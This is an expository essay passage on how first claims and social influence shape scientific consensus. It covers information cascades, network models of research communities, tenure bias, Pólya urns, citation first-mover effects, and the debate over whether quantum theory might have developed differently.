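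Suppose researchers are choosing between answers A and B, which are equally likely at the start, and each researcher's private evidence favours the right answer two times in three. Each piece of evidence then doubles the odds of the answer it favours. If the total evidence is evenly balanced, researchers follow their own evidence.

The first researcher has only her own evidence, so if she chooses A, everyone knows that her evidence favoured A. The odds on A are now 2 to 1. If the second researcher's evidence also favours A, he chooses A and the odds rise to 4 to 1. If his evidence favours B, it cancels hers out. He then follows his own evidence and chooses B, and the third researcher starts from even odds.

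Suppose the first two researchers chose A and the third researcher's evidence favours B. Her evidence cuts the odds on A from 4:1 to 2:1, so she still chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her evidence was, so the fourth researcher learns nothing from her choice. The group is now in an information cascade, in which he and everyone after him start from the same 4:1 odds and choose A.

The chance that a pair of researchers both have correct evidence is 4 in 9, and the chance that both have misleading evidence is 1 in 9. The other 4 times in 9, they disagree and the process starts again. A right cascade is therefore four times as likely as a wrong one, so the group ends up wrong with probability 1/5. A cascade starts after 3.6 choices on average, and the chance that none has started after ten is under 2 per cent.

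If 100 researchers had instead written down their evidence independently and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than 0.1 per cent of the time. A majority of five would be wrong 21 per cent of the time, so a cascade of any length is about as reliable as five researchers who pool their evidence.

The researchers in the cascade can know this. Odds of 4 to 1 amount to 80 per cent confidence, which is exactly how often a cascade is right. An outsider is more likely to go wrong, by taking the agreement of a hundred experts as a hundred pieces of evidence when it is only two.

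The numbers depend a little on what people do when the evidence is balanced. In the original paper they toss a coin, which makes the second person's choice less informative. With the same evidence, the group would then be wrong 2 times in 7.

### What a slightly better first mover does

Bikhchandani and colleagues also considered the case where the first person to choose has better evidence than the others. This case is the closest in their model to a first authoritative claim, because everyone else immediately follows that person.

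Suppose the first researcher is right 68 per cent of the time, and each of the others, going by his own evidence, is right two times in three. The second researcher should then defer to the first even if his own evidence disagrees. His choice therefore reveals nothing about that evidence, and the same is true of everyone after him, so the whole field is wrong 32 per cent of the time, just like the first researcher. If the first researcher were right only 65 per cent of the time, the second would trust his own evidence, and the group would learn something from his choice. Later researchers would then be wrong about 24 per cent of the time, so they would be better off with the slightly less accurate first researcher.

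This result does not apply directly to a real field, because nobody knows their colleagues' accuracy to within a few percentage points. But it shows how a modest, well-deserved reputation can deprive a field of a lot of evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that even in physics, few researchers can examine the evidence for every major theory, so most must accept other people's decisions. They therefore expect a theory's fate to depend on the reputation of its early supporters.

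### How much does publishing the data help?

The cascade depends on researchers seeing each other's choices but not the evidence behind them. If they could see the evidence too, later researchers could use the third researcher's evidence for B even though she chose A. With enough such evidence the group would switch to B, and a large group would almost certainly get the right answer.

Scientists publish data, so cascades should be less of a problem for them than for people choosing a restaurant. In the example, if somebody publishes a single result in favour of B, as strong as one researcher's private evidence, the odds on A fall from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1. The next researcher whose evidence favours B then finds the two sides balanced and chooses B, which breaks the cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how often 1,000 people choosing in turn, each with evidence that is right 75 per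 cent of the time, end up in the correct cascade. They do so 81 per cent of the time without public evidence, 86 per cent with an average of one public result along the way, and 98 per cent with an average of ten.

Researchers also learn much less from a verdict such as "we confirm the accepted value" than from a measurement reported with its error. In a footnote, Bikhchandani and colleagues cite work showing that a group generally reaches the right answer if people can choose from a continuous range instead of a few options. Small differences between their choices then reveal something about the evidence. Cascades also require that people's private evidence be limited in strength. Zollman (2025) notes in *Beliefs and Social Networks* that the group will end up right if somebody occasionally gets evidence strong enough to outweigh any number of earlier choices. Tjio and Levan's slides of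 human chromosomes were close to that kind of evidence.

However, publication can't help with a result that nobody publishes, like the Melanders' count of 46, and it helps less if authors have already adjusted the data to fit the expected answer, as Hsu seems to have done. Readers may also look only at the conclusions, or cite a review without reading the experiments, as most of Greenberg's citation chains suggest. Pooling published data does not remove a systematic error that all the laboratories share.

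### Do people really behave like this?

Psychologists and economists have run the cascade model as a laboratory game. In a typical version, each player privately draws a few marbles from a bag, hears the earlier players' guesses, and then announces whether the bag contains more red or more blue marbles. According to Zollman, groups waste information largely as the model predicts.

Individual players depart from the theory. Some follow their own evidence when they should defer to earlier players, which helps those who choose after them. But players also fail to see that announcements made late in a cascade add no information, so they treat the agreement as stronger evidence than it is. In one experiment, evidence that should have been strong enough to break a cascade did not always break it. Real cascades may therefore be harder to break than the model suggests.

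Evidence from outside the laboratory is suggestive, but it doesn't come from researchers choosing between theories. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) mention patients who refused good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had turned them down. They also cite experiments in which professional traders in Chicago followed others' wrong choices over their own evidence.

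Tonsillectomy is an example closer to science. Surgeons removed the tonsils of millions of children, mostly without need, and the 1992 paper notes that no controlled study or other definitive evidence had prompted them to start. In 1938 the rate in some English regions was half the national average and in others three times as much, and around 1970 the operation was six times more common in New England than in Sweden. The only explanation anyone found was local medical opinion. We would expect this pattern if doctors in each region had copied a few early colleagues, but a few influential medical teachers or differences in how doctors were paid could also produce it without any cascade.

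In the ICML trial, the first speaker did not sway the other reviewers. This is consistent with the model, which predicts no cascade when people can read each other's reasons, as these reviewers could.

### When everyone hears the bad news at once

Researchers who can see each other's evidence can still settle on a wrong answer if no one produces new evidence. The philosopher Kevin Zollman illustrated this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) with an example of four medical researchers. They know how well an old treatment works, but a new one might be better or worse. Their confidence that the new treatment is better is 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent. Each works on whichever treatment she thinks is better, so only the last two test the new one.

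The new treatment is in fact better, but both testers get mildly discouraging results. Such a result occurs 40 per cent of the time if the new treatment is better and 60 per cent of the time if it is worse. The chance that both testers get one here is therefore 16 per cent. Each result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by two-thirds. Once all four have heard both results, their confidence falls to about 18, 30, 32 and 46 per cent. None of them now thinks the new treatment is better, so nobody tests it again. Work on the old treatment reveals nothing about the new one, so they never find out that they were wrong.

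In this example, the group would have been better off if the most confident researcher had known only about her own result. Her confidence would have fallen to 56 per cent and she would have carried on.

Zollman tested whether this holds more generally by running computer simulations of small groups, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. In a *cycle*, researchers sit in a ring and see only their two neighbours' results. A *wheel* also connects one member of the ring to everybody else, and in a *complete network* everyone sees everyone's results. Groups in a cycle found the better treatment most often, followed by those in a wheel and then those in a complete network, though groups in a complete network were much faster.

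The wheel resembles a field with one authority whose results everyone reads. It did worse than the cycle but better than the complete network, which has no central figure. When Zollman examined every possible network of up to six researchers, the best predictor of failure was the share of possible connections that existed. Whether some researchers had more connections than others made no difference. In this model, the danger comes from everyone reacting to the same early result, whoever obtained it.

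If the new treatment is worse, the group in the model always finds out, because anyone who believes in it keeps testing it. The model can therefore explain how a field might drop a good idea too early, but not why it would keep believing a bad one that researchers were actively testing, such as the link between the serotonin transporter gene and depression.

### How often does the network matter?

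In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) repeated the simulations with other numbers and found that the advantage of limited communication mostly disappeared.

A round of 1,000 patients can mislead a researcher when the new treatment is only slightly better than the old one. If the new treatment works 50.1 per cent of the time, it will look worse than the old one in about 46 per cent of rounds, so a run of bad results is common. If it works 52.5 per cent of the time, this happens in only about 5 per cent of rounds. With ten researchers, Rosenstock and colleagues found no difference between the cycle and the complete network when the new treatment worked at least 52.5 per cent of the time, and a gap of less than two percentage points at 51 per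 cent.

Larger groups also did well however they communicated. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network got the right answer 99.12 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the cycle. But the complete network took 20 rounds on average, while the cycle took 1,977.

Limited communication therefore helps only when the problem is hard, whether because the options are very similar, the group is small, or each batch of data is small. On easier problems, it just slows everyone down. Zollman had written that the ranking of the networks stayed the same for any setting of the model. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the ranking reverse, but over much of the range of settings they could not detect any difference between the networks.

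They concluded that we should be less confident that the effect is common in real fields, because nobody knows which settings describe which field. That seems right, though the difficult settings are plausible. In psychiatric research on gene–environment interactions, for example, effects are tiny and samples are small, so chance results can mislead a whole group.

The consequences of settling on a wrong answer also matter. With Zollman's numbers, doctors who drop the better treatment lose one success per thousand patients, so the mistake does little harm. But two theories can predict nearly the same results in today's experiments and still differ greatly in what they imply about the world, so abandoning the right theory could be a much more serious mistake.

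Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd to suggest that scientists should share less data just when data are scarce. A field could also avoid dropping an option too early by demanding more evidence first, or by having some members keep testing unpopular options. In a 2010 version of the model, Zollman found that strong initial opinions also kept a group from giving up on an option too early, but when combined with limited communication, they kept the researchers divided indefinitely.

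### Looking for a real example

Experiments with people give the general idea some support. Zollman's 2025 review cites several studies in which groups searched for the best solution to a difficult puzzle. Limiting communication sometimes improved their results because members tried more varied solutions. The experiments were short, and the participants were not scientists with careers to protect.

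Historical support is weaker. Zollman illustrated his mechanism with the search for ulcer bacteria, but Radomski and colleagues showed that researchers had largely given up the bacterial hypothesis before the study that supposedly ended it. They also argue that a replacement example will be hard to find, because it would need researchers who were working on the better hypothesis and dropped it mainly because a misleading result had spread quickly. When a good hypothesis is under attack, a field usually splits into camps, and some people keep working on it. Mendel's genetics and Wegener's continental drift are famous neglected ideas, but Radomski and colleagues do not think that fast communication explains the neglect of either.

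They add that a widely read result also attracts more critics, who may notice its errors. Zollman's model leaves this out, because the simulated researchers accept every result as reported. If critics in real fields are quick enough, more communication could correct errors as well as spread them. The model shows that good communication could end the testing of a better idea too soon, but nobody has yet documented a clear case of this.

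### When scientists choose their successors

The researchers in these models change their minds when the evidence changes. In *Beetles*, Akerlof and Michaillat (2017) instead assumed that scientists keep the beliefs they learned from their supervisors, so a field changes only when different people get permanent jobs.

The title refers to experiments at the University of Chicago in the 1950s and 1960s. Entomologists put two species of flour beetle into jars with plenty of food and expected the fitter species to win. One species always died out, but not always the same one. The beetles eat eggs and are more likely to eat those of the other species, so whichever species got ahead tended to stay ahead.

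In the model, tenured scientists follow either an old paradigm or a new one that describes the world better. They train students, who adopt their supervisor's paradigm and later apply for tenure. A randomly chosen tenured scientist evaluates each candidate. The new paradigm leads to better research on average, so without bias its followers would get tenure at least as often as followers of the old one. Akerlof and Michaillat call the difference between these two success rates the *Youden index*, or J, which measures how well the evaluation separates good paradigms from bad ones. But evaluators are biased, so they add ε to the chances of candidates who share their paradigm and subtract ε from the chances of those who do not.

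Suppose that, without bias, 60 per cent of the new paradigm's followers and 50 per cent of the old paradigm's followers would get tenure, so the new paradigm's advantage, J, is 10 percentage points. Suppose also that bias, ε, raises the tenure rate for candidates from an evaluator's own camp by 10 points and lowers it for the other camp by 10 points. An evaluator from the old camp then gives tenure to 60 per cent of old-paradigm candidates and 50 per cent of new-paradigm candidates, while an evaluator from the new camp gives it to 40 per cent of old-paradigm candidates and 70 per cent of new-paradigm candidates.

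If the new paradigm starts with 10 per cent of the tenured posts, nine out of ten evaluators are from the old camp. New-paradigm candidates succeed 52 per cent of the time and old-paradigm candidates 58 per cent. The old camp grows faster, so the new one has an even smaller share of the evaluators next time, and it eventually disappears. If the new paradigm had started with 30 per cent, its candidates would have had the advantage, and it would have taken over.

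The general condition is that the false paradigm persists if

- the bias is more than half as large as the advantage that good evaluation gives the better paradigm (ε > J/2), and
- the better paradigm's starting share of tenured posts is below ½ × (1 − J/2ε).

With a bias of 10 percentage points, the starting share that the better paradigm needs depends on the quality of the evaluation as follows.

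| Advantage of better-paradigm candidates without bias (J) | Share of tenured posts the better paradigm needs at the start |
|---|---|
| 0 points | More than 50% |
| 5 points | More than 37.5% |
| 10 points | More than 25% |
| 15 points | More than 12.5% |
| 20 points or more | Any share above zero |

A new idea almost always starts with few supporters, so the bias matters most in fields where evidence does little to distinguish good theories from bad ones. In those fields J is very small, and even a small bias can exceed half of it. If J is zero, the field still reaches complete agreement, but on whichever paradigm had more supporters at the start, so its agreement is no sign that it has learned anything.

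A paradigm that is losing ground can recover only if the evaluation improves. With a 10 per cent share and the same bias, J would have to rise from 10 to more than 16 points. Akerlof and Michaillat give the example of Galileo's telescopes. Astronomers had been able to explain away awkward observations by adding more circles to the old Earth-centred system, but better observations made this much harder.

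The false paradigm can win even without any bias if it trains more students. Suppose that followers of the old, false paradigm train 25 students for every 20 trained by followers of the new one. If 50 per cent of the old side's students and 60 per cent of the new side's get tenure, the old side gains 12.5 tenured researchers for every 12 on the new side, and slowly takes over. A paradigm that offers plenty of manageable projects could have this advantage. The focus on stomach acid, for example, gave researchers more to do than the search for bacteria did.

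### What supports the tenure model?

There is reasonable evidence that the bias exists. The sociologist Michèle Lamont, whom Akerlof and Michaillat cite, found that academics favour people from their own school of thought, and reviewers in Mahoney's study marked down manuscripts that went against their views. But the size of the bias also matters, because in the model 2 percentage points and 20 can lead to opposite outcomes, and neither Lamont's nor Mahoney's work measures the bias in tenure decisions.

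The assumption that scientists never change their minds is harder to defend. Cytologists gave up 48 chromosomes within months, Eccles abandoned his electrical theory, and the psychologists in McDiarmid's study moved their beliefs a long way towards the replication results. If established scientists sometimes convert to the better paradigm and seldom convert back, it could win with far fewer initial supporters. But people convert when the evidence is clear, so conversions should be rarest in fields with weak tests, which are the fields the model describes.

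Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of False Paradigms in Low-Power Sciences*, offer four historical examples:

- sixteenth-century astronomers' failure to adopt the Sun-centred system
- the persistence of bloodletting in the nineteenth century
- economists' neglect of underconsumption theory, which blames slumps on too little spending, in the early twentieth century
- surgeons' long use of radical mastectomy, a drastic operation for breast cancer.

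These cases fit the claim that errors can last when evidence is weak or available evidence goes unused. They provide less evidence about the tenure mechanism, because sixteenth-century astronomers had nothing like modern tenure, and surgeons can keep performing an outdated operation regardless of who gets the university posts.

The dispute about adult neurons is a better match in some ways. An information cascade should have ended long before the 1990s, because a little public evidence is enough to break it, and Altman had published his in 1962. Both he and Kaplan left the subject, so they trained fewer successors in it than they might have. Opinion changed after better stains made the test stronger. But the sceptics did not simply retire and get replaced by the other side, since even Rakic's laboratory eventually reported new neurons, which the model does not allow for.

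A direct test would compare how well similar candidates do when their evaluators share their theoretical views and when they don't. It would also need to measure how much better followers of the truer theory would do under neutral evaluators. That is difficult during a dispute, because nobody yet knows which theory is truer.

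## Would a different first claim have led the field elsewhere?

In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, a different start can lead a field to a different answer. Cytologists counting human chromosomes, however, would have reached 46 once they had better slides, whatever Painter had published. Nobody can rerun the history of a real field to see which pattern is more typical, so researchers have built models, repeated small artificial histories in experiments, and tried to work out how real histories could have gone differently.

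### An urn with two balls

The simplest model of cumulative advantage is an urn that the mathematician George Pólya described in the 1920s. It starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same colour and repeats this indefinitely. If the first ball drawn is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the second draw has a two-in-three chance of being red.

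Red's share swings widely at first and then settles, because each new ball changes the share less as the urn fills. It settles at a different value in each run, perhaps near 12 per cent in one and near 70 in the next. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* explains that, before the first draw, every final share between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely.

The early draws largely determine the outcome. The colour that comes out first ends up in the majority three times in four, and a colour that comes out in all of the first three draws does so 15 times in 16. The first ten draws account for 83 per cent of the variance between runs, a measure of how much their outcomes differ, and all later draws together account for the rest.

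If red and black stand for two rival claims, the urn shows that one can attract most of the followers without being better. Someone who saw only a finished urn, 80 per cent red, might look for an advantage that red never had. However, nobody in this model learns anything about the claims, and slightly different rules produce completely different outcomes.

In one variant, each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one ball of the other colour. This urn always ends up half red and half black, because even a slight push against the leading colour eventually erases the effect of the early draws. That can take extremely long, however. With 1,000 balls against one, the number of draws has to grow more than 10¹⁵⁰-fold for the average imbalance to halve. With ten against one, it has to grow about 45-fold.

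Suppose instead that the feedback is stronger, and the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of the number of its balls. A colour with twice as many balls as another is then four times as likely to be drawn. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) describes a result in which, from some point on, only one colour will ever be drawn. This is closer to lock-in, although neither colour is better than the other.

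### Choices that improve as more people make them

The economist Brian Arthur showed that deliberate, well-informed choices can behave like the urn with strong feedback. He set out the idea in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), and later published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). In his model, two technologies, A and B, compete, and each becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Half of the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order.

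Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two technologies, A and B, and that each is worth 10 to a buyer who prefers it and 5 to one who does not, plus 1 for every earlier adopter of the same technology. While A and B have similar numbers of adopters, buyers follow their own taste. But if A happens to get six adopters ahead, it becomes the better choice even for people who prefer B, and everyone chooses it from then on. With these numbers, one technology gets six ahead after 36 buyers on average, and A and B are equally likely to do so.

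The winner can also be the worse option. Suppose all buyers are alike, A is worth 10 plus 1 for each earlier adopter, and B is worth 8 plus 2 for each. The first buyer takes A, and so does everyone after, because B remains worth 8 as long as nobody uses it. If the first three had taken B, it would have been worth 14 to the fourth, whereas A is worth 13 after three adopters. This is lock-in in the strict sense, since the group has a better alternative but no single buyer has a reason to switch.

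It is less clear how much of this applies to science. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, gives the example of a track gauge, which becomes more valuable to a railway as more connecting lines use it. A false chromosome count does not become truer as more people accept it. Arthur's model therefore suits the tools scientists share, such as units, notation and methods. It may also suit theoretical frameworks, because a framework with many followers has more textbooks, worked problems and trained students.

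Sterman and Wittenberg simulated competition between such frameworks, using Kuhn's account of paradigms. *Path Dependence, Competition, and Succession in the Dynamics of Scientific Revolution* (Wittenberg and Sterman, 1999) is the published version, and the working paper *Self-Organization, Competition, and Succession in the Dynamics of Scientific Revolution* (Sterman and Wittenberg, 1993) gives detailed numbers. Scientists in the model solve puzzles, and success raises their confidence and attracts recruits. As a paradigm solves more puzzles, the remaining ones get harder, anomalies accumulate and followers begin to leave. Each paradigm's intrinsic capacity sets how far it can go before this happens.

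The working paper pools 57 simulation runs of 2,000 years each, in which 350 of 1,026 new paradigms became dominant. A new paradigm's chance of success depended on how confident the followers of the established paradigm were when it appeared and how many other rivals it faced. Its capacity had no statistically significant effect. In one run, two paradigms appeared four years apart during the same crisis. The later one had 13 per cent more capacity, and for a few years the two had the same number of followers. The earlier one won because its followers had solved slightly more puzzles and were a little more confident.

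The weak effect of capacity is partly built into the model, though. The difficulty of the next puzzle equals the number already solved divided by the paradigm's capacity. After ten solved puzzles, the difficulty is 0.025 for a paradigm with a capacity of 400 and 0.0125 for one with 800. Both are so small that scientists can hardly tell a strong paradigm from a weak one when they choose. The strength of some real theories is clear much sooner. In 1915, Einstein's general relativity immediately explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that had puzzled astronomers for decades. Even in the simulation, stronger paradigms tended to last longer once they were dominant, and every dominant paradigm eventually ran out of puzzles it could solve, so a poor start could delay the field by centuries but did not trap it permanently.

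### The first papers on a subject

Citations offer a way to look for cumulative advantage in real fields. In the 1970s, the physicist Derek de Solla Price proposed that papers attract new citations roughly in proportion to those they already have, much as colours in the urn gain balls. Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, worked out that a field's earliest papers should then receive far more citations than later ones, almost regardless of content, because at first there is little else to cite. They should also keep that lead indefinitely.

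Newman tested the prediction on 2,407 papers about the theory of networks, published between 1998 and 2008. The first tenth of the papers averaged 101 citations each, the second tenth 26, and the last tenth 0.08. This decline closely matched the model. *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016) found a similar pattern in one branch of network theory, where the founding paper had 9.78 times as many citations as the trend among 692 later papers would predict.

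Part of the citation gap Newman found between early and later papers comes from how he chose his sample. He started with five early, well-cited papers and added the papers that cited them, so the sample was bound to include highly cited early papers. The most cited had 2,623 citations, which adds about 11 to the early papers' average of 101. He found a similar advantage for early papers on "strange matter" in particle physics, but none in research on adult neural stem cells. He suggested that the neural papers had joined an established field instead of starting a new one. Some later papers did much better than his model predicts. One from 2006 had only 63 citations but stood further above its contemporaries than the paper with 2,623.

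An early paper might also have more citations because it was better, or because it deserves credit for raising the subject. Fourie (2026), in *Testing for path dependence in economic history publications*, therefore separates path dependence from *persistence*, meaning only that papers with many early citations also have many later ones. Early luck could produce persistence, but so could merit, because good papers should attract readers both early and late.

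Fourie followed 1,262 articles in four economic history journals and found that those with twice as many citations after two years tended to have about 72 per cent more after five to eight years. The journal, year, topic, authors' institutions and similar facts explained only about a fifth of the differences in early citations. The unexplained part still predicted later citations, with a coefficient of 0.77, compared with 1.07 for the explained part. Fourie thinks this is hard to attribute to quality alone, but accepts that citation data cannot settle the question.

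This caution is justified, and perhaps should go further. Title length and an author's seniority are poor measures of an article's quality, so it makes sense that they predict its reception badly. Readers may have recognised merits that were not in the data. Fourie's best evidence for luck is that articles received about 5 per cent fewer early citations for each place further back in an issue. But editors tended to put articles by more eminent authors nearer the front, so placement was not random.

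### Running history again

Separating merit from luck requires running the same competition several times from the start. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did this with pop music in the Music Lab, an online experiment they published in *Science* in 2006. More than 14,000 people, mostly teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download any they liked. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to an independent group, which saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", each starting with no downloads, where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

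Every world had the same songs and people were assigned to worlds at random, so differences between the worlds had to come from chance and copying. Download counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so, and the hits differed from one world to another. Both effects were stronger in a second version of the experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads. Songs that did best in the independent group rarely did badly in the worlds, and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could rank almost anywhere. Watts later gave the example of a song that ranked 26th in the independent group but first in one world and 40th in another.

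In a 2008 follow-up, Salganik and Watts turned the popularity ranking upside down and let new visitors continue from there. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs gradually recovered. This resembles the urn with a slight push against the leader, where a strong enough signal eventually outweighs a bad start.

*Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (Chupilkin, 2026) adapted the Music Lab to scientific papers, using 1,000 AI agents as readers, all fresh copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent received the titles and abstracts of all 114 research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025 and chose which to read in full. Half of the agents were divided among five communities where they chose independently, and the rest among five communities where each agent could see how many earlier members had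 picked each paper.

| | Independent communities | Communities that saw earlier choices |
|---|---|---|
| Papers chosen per agent | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| Papers that anyone chose, out of 114 | 90 | 73 |
| Concentration of choices (Gini coefficient, where 0 means all papers were equally popular) | 0.753 | 0.844 |

Agents who saw earlier choices picked fewer papers and ignored more of the journal, but their overall ranking of the papers was almost the same as that of the independent agents, with a correlation of 0.953. This figure probably overstates how similar the communities were. It compares totals across all five communities of each kind, so differences between single communities can cancel out, and many papers that nobody chose come last in both rankings. The communities that saw earlier choices differed more from one another than the independent ones did, partly because they made fewer choices.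 When Chupilkin compared equal numbers of choices, the extra divergence shrank by roughly 40 per cent.

A second experiment tested the effect of luck directly. Chupilkin took 20 papers of middling appeal and, in each of 20 new communities, gave a random half of them five invented selections at the start. Later agents chose a paper 60 per cent of the time when it had this boost and 14.45 per cent of the time when it did not. The difference did not fade over the ten agents in each community.

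This effect is much stronger than a real paper is likely to get from a few early readers. The first agent in each community saw five selections beside ten papers and none beside the other 104, which is an unusually clear hint. The agents also judged only abstracts and did not read the papers they chose, so none of them could find out that a popular paper was wrong.

The agents are limited evidence about human fields because they are copies of one model, with far more similar tastes than economists have. This similarity helps explain why the same favourites won in every community. Human communities might diverge more because they have more varied opinions to amplify, or less because specialists trust their own judgement. The agents' choices also did not closely match human ones. Their correlation with the papers' real citations was below 0.3, and their correlation with downloads was almost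 zero. The experiment shows that a visible count is enough to narrow a community's attention and make early luck last, even when everybody sees every abstract. Measuring how strong these effects are among economists would require an experiment with them.

### Could physicists have settled on another quantum theory?

Both experiments concern attention, and people's tastes in songs are neither true nor false. Quantum mechanics is the best-known case in which a whole field might have settled on a different account of the same facts.

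Quantum theory predicts the probabilities of the results when physicists measure an atom or electron. According to the view that became standard, associated with Niels Bohr in Copenhagen, a particle generally has no definite position or spin until someone measures it. A *hidden-variable* theory says that extra, unknown facts determine the results. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that seemed to rule out such theories.

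Von Neumann assumed that the value of a sum always equals the sum of the values. An electron's spin, in suitable units, always measures +1 or −1 along any direction. If hidden variables fixed the spins along two perpendicular directions in advance, those values would add up to −2, 0 or 2. But measuring the quantity that quantum theory defines as the sum of the two spins gives +1.41 or −1.41, so on von Neumann's assumption hidden variables are impossible.

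In 1935 Grete Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher, pointed out the weakness in von Neumann's proof. Quantum theory requires results to add up only for averages over many particles. Measuring the combined quantity takes a third arrangement of the apparatus, so the individual results need not add up. By assuming that they did, von Neumann had assumed most of what he wanted to prove. Physicists took almost no notice of her essay, which appeared in a little-read philosophical series.

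In 1952 the American physicist David Bohm published a working hidden-variable theory, in which particles always have definite positions and a wave guides their motion. It gives the same predictions as standard quantum mechanics. John Bell, a physicist from Northern Ireland, later wrote that in 1952 he "saw the impossible done". In a paper published in 1966, Bell raised essentially the same objection as Hermann, apparently without knowing of hers.

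The philosopher and physicist James Cushing argued in a 1994 book that Bohr's account of quantum mechanics became standard partly through historical accident. Louis de Broglie had presented an early version of David Bohm's rival theory in 1927. Cushing thought that if physicists had developed it then, it could have become the standard account, and Bohr's would have seemed strange and unnecessary. The two accounts make the same predictions, so experiments could not have led physicists to switch from one to the other.

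Von Neumann's proof may seem to be the first authoritative claim that prevented this. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend recalled a discussion after one of Bohr's lectures in which Bohr's supporters answered objections by mentioning the proof, which ended the argument. He doubted that many of them could have explained it.

But the dates do not fit the idea that the proof stopped an active programme. De Broglie had met criticism and given up his theory before 1932. Von Neumann's book was difficult, and no English translation appeared until 1955. Dennis Dieks, a philosopher of physics, argues that von Neumann never claimed to exclude every hidden-variable theory, only those that kept quantum theory's way of representing physical quantities. He adds that leading physicists did not dismiss Bohm's theory as impossible, but objected that its measurements generally don't reveal properties the particles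 already had. David Mermin and Rüdiger Schack disagree with him about the proof and think von Neumann made a real oversight. Their dispute is about what the proof meant, not how it affected other physicists. On the available evidence, the proof probably had an effect like that of Palmer's report on stomach bacteria, which mostly confirmed what colleagues already believed.

Physicists also had reasons to prefer the standard theory. Bohm's theory made no new predictions, was often harder to calculate with, and let distant particles influence each other instantly, which fits badly with relativity. Politics may have played a part too, since Bohm had lost his post at Princeton during the anti-communist investigations and was working in Brazil.

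Cushing's case is still stronger than most, because it does not assume that physicists ignored any experiment. A different start would not have changed the predictions, but it might well have changed which questions physicists asked. Bell noticed the instant influences in Bohm's theory and asked whether every hidden-variable theory must have them. His answer, in 1964, led to decades of experiments on entangled particles. If physicists had taken de Broglie's theory seriously in 1927, somebody might have asked the same question much earlier.

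### Is there more than one route to a good science?

Philosophers call the general version of this question the contingency problem. Ian Hacking set it out in *The Social Construction of What?* (1999). A *contingentist* thinks that physics could have developed quite differently, without quarks for example, and been just as successful. An *inevitabilist* thinks that any physics as successful as ours would have contained something equivalent to our main results. Hacking rated himself 2 on a scale from 1 (most inevitabilist) to 5 (most contingentist).

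Inevitabilists can ask their opponents to produce the alternative science. Contingentists answer that this is unfair, because a rival physics would need as many people and as much money as the real one, and nobody will pay for it. The French philosopher Léna Soler explains why even a finished alternative might not settle the dispute. If the two sciences could be joined, inevitabilists would call them parts of a single science. If they were too different to join, it would be hard to show that they were equally good.

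In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mabrok (2026) takes an extreme contingentist position, arguing that science is almost certainly stuck with frameworks worse than others it could have had. Mabrok compares science to a walker who always heads downhill and stops in the nearest hollow, never reaching the deepest valley. But Mabrok assumes that a better framework exists and doesn't describe a complete one. One of Mabrok's own cases also suggests the opposite. Before the First World War, British and German researchers had rival theories of how a wing produces lift, and the British eventually adopted the German one. Mabrok attributes this to wartime momentum and to the theory working well enough. But working well enough for aircraft designers is evidence for a theory, and in this case researchers who started with different theories ended up with the same one.

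The historian Gregory Radick argues that genetics might have developed a different emphasis if the English biologist W. F. R. Weldon had finished his book on inheritance before he died in 1906. Textbooks traditionally begin with Gregor Mendel's peas, in which single factors produce clear-cut traits. Weldon objected that real peas come in many intermediate colours and that a factor's effect depends on its surroundings. Radick and Annie Jamieson tried out a version of this alternative by teaching a genetics course built on Weldon's ideas. Students who took it came to believe less strongly that genes determine traits, while those on a conventional course did not. The study was small and exploratory, and it compared two ways of teaching the same science. Still, it makes it plausible that a field's first examples affect how people think about its results long after the facts are settled.

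Inevitabilists often point to discoveries that more than one person made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases. Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger reached quantum mechanics by very different routes in 1925 and 1926, and their theories proved mathematically equivalent.

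These cases show that a particular step was likely once a field had reached a certain point. They are weaker evidence on whether the field had to reach that point, because the discoverers had mostly read the same books. Darwin and Wallace, for example, both credited Thomas Malthus's essay on population. Communities that had no contact with each other are a better test. The Maya invented a symbol for zero independently of Asia, which suggests that some mathematics would arise almost anywhere.

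The choice of a first claim may be less open than in the urn model. Horne, Kobaş and Cimpian (2025), in *Historical and experimental evidence that inherent properties are overweighted*, examined major changes of explanation across the history of Western science. The first explanations tended to rely on a thing's own nature, while later ones took more account of its surroundings and relations to other things. For example, Aristotle held that stones fall because it is their nature, an explanation that gave way to gravity acting between bodies. In nine experiments, two of them with 275 practising scientists from leading departments, people also tended to explain unfamiliar phenomena by a thing's own nature. Horne and colleagues attribute this tendency to limits on attention and memory, which narrow the range of explanations people consider at first.

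If they are right, many fields would begin with a similar mistake even if history were rerun many times. Lucky first claims would be rarer than a contingentist might hope, and corrections would usually go in a predictable direction. The historical evidence has a gap, though, because a study of major changes in explanation would miss any first explanation that turned out to be right. The experiments avoid this problem, but they recorded first guesses, and a field does not accept every guess.

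## What makes a field less dependent on its first answer?

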